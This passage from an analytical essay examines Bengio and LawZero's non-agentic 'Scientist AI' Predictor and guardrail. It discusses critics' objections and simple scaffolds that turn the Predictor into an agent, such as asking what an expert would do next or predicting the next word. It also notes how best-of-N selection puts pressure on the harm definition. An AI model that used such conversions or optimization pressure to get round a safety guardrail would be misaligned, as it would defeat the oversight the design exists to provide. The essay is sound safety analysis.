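This works only for beliefs that words can express, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem isn't fully solved. The limitation seems especially important for intent modelling, because someone may know from the way a friend said "it's fine" that it wasn't, but be unable to explain how they knew.

### Can a predictor keep up without acting?

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post criticizing the 2025 proposal, argues that a system has to act to learn what causes what. If guests who arrive late also leave early, then arriving late might make people leave early, or both might come from not wanting to be there. More observations of the same kind won't show which is true. The host could find out by asking some guests to come later and seeing when they leave. The post concludes that LawZero will always be behind laboratories that let their systems explore.

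The claim that a passive system can't learn causes is too strong, though it would probably learn many of them more slowly than an active one. Its training data would include experiments that people had already carried out. One commenter also replied that causes usually come before effects, and that people are usually right when they say one thing caused another. Someone answered that a system relying on such reports would only index human knowledge and would not be a scientist. Such an index would still be very useful for modelling intent, because people have written a great deal about why they and others do things.

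Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search databases, run code or collect new information for the Predictor. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, its training must reward better predictions, not effects in the world. New documents must go through contextualisation before the Predictor uses them. Separating the parts in this way might also answer Gwern's argument for agents, but in both cases it would probably make the system slower.

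A commenter on Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal suggested that if agency helps a system reach a given level of ability, a predictor without it will need more computing power to reach the same level. The extra computing could then make an agent more likely to emerge by accident. Nobody has measured whether this risk would outweigh the benefit of safer training.

In April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked Bengio why AI companies weren't investing more in Scientist AI if it could be more capable than current systems. Bengio answered that the mathematics wasn't yet public and that competition kept the companies focused on small changes to existing methods. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that the design would be competitive. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, but training a Predictor at the scale of the leading models would cost billions.

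### No trained Predictor yet

Bengio and colleagues list what contextualisation must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. Sorting sentences is harder than the party example makes it look. A news report that quotes a politician summarising a study contains several claims by different people, and the rewriting has to attribute each one correctly.

The design also requires a new network that did not start as a language model. Bengio and colleagues think fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data would still be a useful test of whether the method improves honesty and reasoning. Their safety argument wouldn't cover such a model, because it would have first learned to imitate people.

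LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from a trained Predictor. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and testing the core components, and in November Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system. Scientist AI can't yet serve as a counterexample to the agency step, because nobody has shown that it can infer people's intent well on any test. There also seems to be no detailed outside criticism of the 2026 theorem, since the objections above from outside LawZero concern the earlier proposal.

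### Turning the Predictor into an agent

The theorem doesn't cover misuse or the safety of agents built on the Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that the Predictor can form part of an agentic system. The 2025 proposal already warned that someone could make it one by repeatedly asking what to do next. There are at least two other simple ways:

- A scaffold can ask what an expert would do next in the user's position, and do that.
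- It can ask which word probably comes next in a text. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good enough Predictor could make the same word predictions as a language model, so a scaffold could use it to write and act as one.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting the public ask only about facts, not about the behaviour of agents. This would block the question about the expert, but also most questions about what people want or will do. The Predictor's ability to model intent would then be available mainly to the guardrail and to people with special access.

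In the discussion of the 2025 proposal, Raymond D argued that the line between agents and predictors is too sharp, since somebody can play the chess moves that a program only rates, as with Maia's predictions. A defender replied that an agent selects outputs that lead to its goal, so its outputs depend on how people will respond to them, whereas an oracle's outputs depend only on what is true. Both points seem right, since Raymond D was describing the whole system, including whoever acts on the ratings, and the defender was describing only the program.

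Bengio treats the conversion as a planned step as well as a form of misuse. He told Wiblin that the world is demanding agents, and that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agent based on the same principles. The agent would estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Bengio expects similar mathematical guarantees to hold for it, but the July 2026 paper doesn't provide them.

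This concedes most of the mild reading of the agency step, which says that predictors tend to become agents because the conversion is easy and useful. LawZero disagrees about where the goals should be. In Scientist AI they would be in scaffold code, where people could read or delete them, and the Predictor would have none. That would be a substantial improvement on an agent whose goals nobody can locate, but it wouldn't ensure that the goals were good. As LawZero puts it, the Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it doesn't care about the principle. It would therefore work equally well for a scaffold with a harmful goal.

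An agent that chooses, from many actions, the one with the best estimate would also put the Predictor under the same optimization pressure that a reward model faces in best-of-N selection. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that withstood this pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their theorem doesn't need such a robust definition, because it uses the definition of harm only to decide which of the Predictor's answers to withhold.
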